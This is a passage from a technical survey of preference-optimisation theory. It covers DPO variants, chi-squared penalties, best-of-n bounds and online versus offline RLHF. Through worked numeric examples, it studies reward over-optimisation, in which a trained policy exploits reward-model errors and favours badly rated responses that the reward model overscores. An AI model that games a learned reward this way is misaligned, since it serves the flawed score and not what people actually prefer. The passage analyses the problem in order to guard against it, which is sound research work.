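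If the order of the two optimisations can be reversed, the problem has a simple form, which they call regularised preference optimisation (RPO). It is the DPO loss plus

ηβ · E_baseline[−log π(y | x)],

where η sets the weight of the adversarial term. The addition is an ordinary supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate the baseline's responses, for which they use the preferred responses in the dataset.

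A small example shows the effect of adding the imitation loss to DPO. Three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy produces them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. The dataset contains one comparison, in which *a* beat *b*. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of *b*'s probability to *a*'s, so it is as low as possible whenever *b* has probability zero. A policy that produces *a* and *c* half the time each therefore minimises this loss, although its average true reward is 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675. The imitation loss falls as the probability of *a* rises, so with it added, the best solution is to produce *a* every time.

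The theorem for the theoretical method assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, that rewards lie between 0 and R, and that the coverage coefficient C is finite for π*. With β = 1/√n and a suitable η, the regret is at most

[√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √log(N/δ) + 4 · KL(π*‖π₀)] / (4√n),

where N is now a covering number. With R = 1, a million candidates, C = 2.8 and 100,000 pairs, this is about 1.0, which is the whole range of the reward. Lowering it to 0.26 would take about 1.5 million pairs. Part of the cost comes from C², which replaces C because the recommended η does not depend on how well the data cover π*.

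Extending the theorem to RPO requires a condition on the reward class that makes the reversal valid. Convex classes satisfy it, including linear rewards with a convex parameter set. Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that the corresponding convexity condition on policies is unrealistic for language models, and prove that DPO combined with an imitation loss can fail without that condition.

### Comparing the penalties when data are missing

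Their illustration has one prompt and four responses. With n comparisons, the reference policy produces A half the time, B and C with probability 1/(2n) each, and D otherwise. There are only two candidate reward models, and both score A at 0.5 and D at 0. The first, which is the true reward, scores B at 1 and C at 0, and the second swaps those two scores.

About 14% of datasets contain neither B nor C. The two candidates then fit the labels equally well, and maximum likelihood may return the wrong one. No method could reliably find B from such data, but a method should still be able to match a policy that always gives A, since that policy's d2 is only 2. The next table shows the regret against that policy when n is 10,000 and the developers optimise the wrong reward model with each penalty. The chi-squared penalty is (β/2) · d2.

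| β | Regret, KL penalty | Regret, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.0007 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The reference policy's own regret is 0.25, so training with a KL penalty at β = 0.05 is worse than not training. The trained policy produces C, which has a true reward of zero, 69% of the time. It also produces A less often than the reference policy does, although the data contain only good evidence about A. The chi-squared penalty works over a wide range of β and becomes unsafe only when β is close to 1/n.

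A KL penalty works fairly well here if β is near 0.1, so this example alone shows only that the penalty is sensitive to β. Huang, Zhan and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that every β can fail. An imitation loss does not help here. Swapping B and C turns one candidate into the other, and the dataset contains neither response, so the loss is the same for both candidates.

Their theorem for χPO, the variant of DPO with a chi-squared penalty, gives a regret of at most order

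V · e^(2R) · √(d2(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

The guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the optimum under the combined penalty, and that the differences in reward implied by the policies never exceed V. The best β depends on d2(π*), which developers do not know because the ideal policy is unknown. Choosing β without it gives a bound that depends on d2(π*) rather than its square root, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best value from data. The guarantee also relies on the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, which a numerical score may not be able to explain, they prove that a guarantee based on single-policy coverage is impossible.

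### Best-of-n and the limit for every method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study methods that leave the reference policy unchanged and use the reward model only to choose among its samples. They take the reward model as given, with root mean squared error s on the prompt in question. For any such method and any coverage level C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a true reward, a reward model with that error and a policy π* with d2(π*) ≤ C such that

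J(π*) − J(π̂) ≥ ¼ · s · √C.

The pessimistic guarantee derived above is 2s√d2(π*), which is within a factor of eight of the best possible in the worst case. More computation cannot remove this limit, because it comes from information the reward model does not provide.

Best-of-n can get close to the limit if the developers choose n well. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and π* has a maximum weight of M. One could imitate π* by drawing responses from the reference policy and accepting each with probability w/M. This fails to accept any of n draws with probability at most e^(−n/M). When it succeeds, best-of-n chooses a response that scores at least as high as the accepted one. Combining this with the second moment of best-of-n, n²/(2n − 1), gives

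J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ s√d2(π*) + e^(−n/M) + s · n/√(2n − 1).

The next table uses s = 0.02 and a π* that draws only from the best tenth of the reference policy's responses, so M and d2 are both 10.

| n | Underrating of π* | Missing good responses | Overrating of the chosen response | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 48 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
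| 256 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The upper bound falls and then rises as n grows, much as gold scores rise and then fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A rising upper bound does not prove that performance gets worse, but Huang, Block and colleagues show that best-of-n can deteriorate when n is too large. Best-of-n also falls short of the best possible guarantee when d2(π*) is moderate but M is very large, because developers then need a large n to find the most heavily weighted responses, and a large n makes selecting an overrated response more likely.

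InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-n, uses rejection sampling to imitate the policy that a chi-squared penalty would produce. It matches the lower bound up to constants, and drawing more samples does not cause over-optimisation. In tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while InferenceTimePessimism's levelled off. This is probably the strongest guarantee for the plain true reward among the 2025 and 2026 results considered here, since its upper and lower bounds agree. But it takes s as given, and developers can't measure s for an individual prompt.

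### Faster rates for the penalised objective

Some recent papers get better rates by measuring regret on the penalised objective, E_P[r] − β · KL(P‖Q), instead of on the true reward alone. The penalty makes this objective curved near its maximum, so a small reward error e adds only about e²/β to the regret. The number of labels needed for a regret of ε then grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

These results again differ mainly in the coverage they require. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that an earlier optimal rate of this kind was proved under the assumption that the reference policy covers all policies uniformly. Without pessimism, coverage by the reference policy can be enough, but the required sample size then depends exponentially on 1/β. This is plausible because, with scores between 0 and 1, no optimum has a weight above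 exp(1/β), whatever the reward model's errors. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes a newer pessimistic analysis that needs only single-policy coverage and a sample size polynomial in 1/β. The paper itself proves a similar 1/ε result for a penalty on KL(Q‖P), the divergence in the opposite direction.

*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) reaches the 1/ε rate for Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action. The basic version of its algorithm uses no pessimism and needs only single-policy coverage, but the required number of samples includes the factor exp(H(H + 1)/β), where H is the number of sequential decisions. With a single decision and β = 0.05, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The sample size also grows in proportion to the number of states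 times the number of actions, so the method can't be applied directly to text.

The faster rate does not automatically carry over to the true reward. A policy within ε of the best on the penalised objective can fall short of π* by as much as ε + β · KL(π*‖Q) in true reward. If KL(π*‖Q) is 2.3, β must be below 0.0043 to keep the second term below 0.01. To keep that term proportional to ε, β must shrink in proportion to ε, so if the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/β, it returns to order 1/ε² or worse.

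### Low training error with high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) ask in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* when a low error on the training distribution Q guarantees a good policy. They measure the average absolute error under Q relative to the range of the reward. If Q gives every possible input a positive probability, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but the required error may be very small. If the rarest response has probability q, an average error of ε allows an error of ε/q on that response, so ε has to be well below q.

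The negative result takes the error level ε as fixed. Suppose some policy has a regret of at least L, and Q gives a total probability below ε to everything that policy ever produces. Then there is a reward model with an average error below ε under which that policy is optimal. One such model gives the top score to everything the policy produces and the correct score to everything else. It is wrong only on inputs with a total probability below ε under Q, yet no other policy scores higher.

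The condition is easy to meet for language. If there are more than 1/ε bad policies and no two share an output, Q cannot give every policy's outputs a total probability of ε or more. At least one policy therefore meets the condition, whichever Q the developers choose. For ε = 0.01, 101 ways of answering badly are enough if none of them overlap.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures persist when developers regularise the policy, as in RLHF. Suppose ordinary responses have a true reward of 0.5 and the reward model also scores them 0.5, while one bad response has a true reward of 0 and a score of 1. If the reference policy produces the bad response with probability 0.000045, the reward model's average error under that policy is also 0.000045. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.05, the optimal policy produces the bad response about half the time, and the average true reward falls from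 0.5 to about 0.25.

Raising β to 0.1 reduces the probability of that response to 0.7%, but another bad response with a reference probability of 0.7% would then make up half the policy's output. So a KL penalty protects against errors on sufficiently rare responses. A stronger penalty protects against more of them, but also holds down the probability of rare good responses. In the same example, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.05 limits the probability of the first bad response to about 0.05%.

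These results are compatible with the guarantees for pessimism. Fluri and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best policy and allow any reward model with a low enough training error. The guarantees for pessimism compare the trained policy only with policies that the data cover. If the best policy relies on responses missing from the data, its d2 is very large and the pessimistic guarantee against it is vacuous.

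### Offline and online preference tuning

DPO uses only a fixed set of comparisons, whereas online methods such as PPO also score fresh responses from the policy, usually without new human labels. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song and others prove that DPO needs data covering all policies to find the best one. For online reinforcement learning, it is enough to cover the policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference policy.

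The example with responses a, b and c shows where the difference comes from. DPO's loss contains probabilities only for responses in the dataset, so moving half the policy's output to c does not change the loss. An online method would sample c, so its KL penalty would include the change. Song and others therefore propose a hybrid that adds a KL penalty to DPO. The penalty is estimated from fresh samples and requires no extra labels.

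The weaker condition is still hard to satisfy, because a policy with a small KL divergence can have very large importance weights unless the policy class excludes such policies.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite intuition, that a reward model can lose information from the preference data but cannot add any, and that sampling from the policy creates no new information about what people prefer. If so, it is puzzling that the online methods do better.

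RLHF and DPO are equivalent under ideal conditions. Suppose the formula for the KL-penalised optimum maps each reward model in R to a policy in Π, and every policy in Π comes from a reward model in R in this way. RLHF finds the most likely reward model and then its optimal policy, while DPO searches directly for the policy whose implied reward is most likely. Both find the same policy if optimisation is exact, β is the same and the solution is unique.

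The two results differ in what they assume about the policy class. If all the rewards in R lie between 0 and 1, no policy in the matching class has a weight above exp(1/β), so DPO can't move half its output to an extremely rare response either. Song and others' separation applies when DPO can choose policies that no bounded reward model would produce. An ordinary language model has no such built-in limit, so their assumption seems closer to practice. Imperfect optimisation can also separate the methods, since they may stop at different policies even when their ideal solutions are the same.

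Swamy and colleagues find most support for a different explanation, which applies when judging a response is easier than writing one. A fairly simple reward model can then capture the preferences, and online training considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. The relevant count in the earlier bounds is therefore |R|, which may be far smaller than the number of policies DPO could represent. This advantage depends on the true reward being simple enough for R to contain it or a close approximation.

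Both methods are vulnerable to gaps in the data even when the classes match. In the example with responses A to D, DPO and exactly optimised RLHF produce the same policy from the same wrong reward model, so they have the same regret. A few human comparisons between C and A would reveal the mistake, whereas unlabelled samples from the policy would not.
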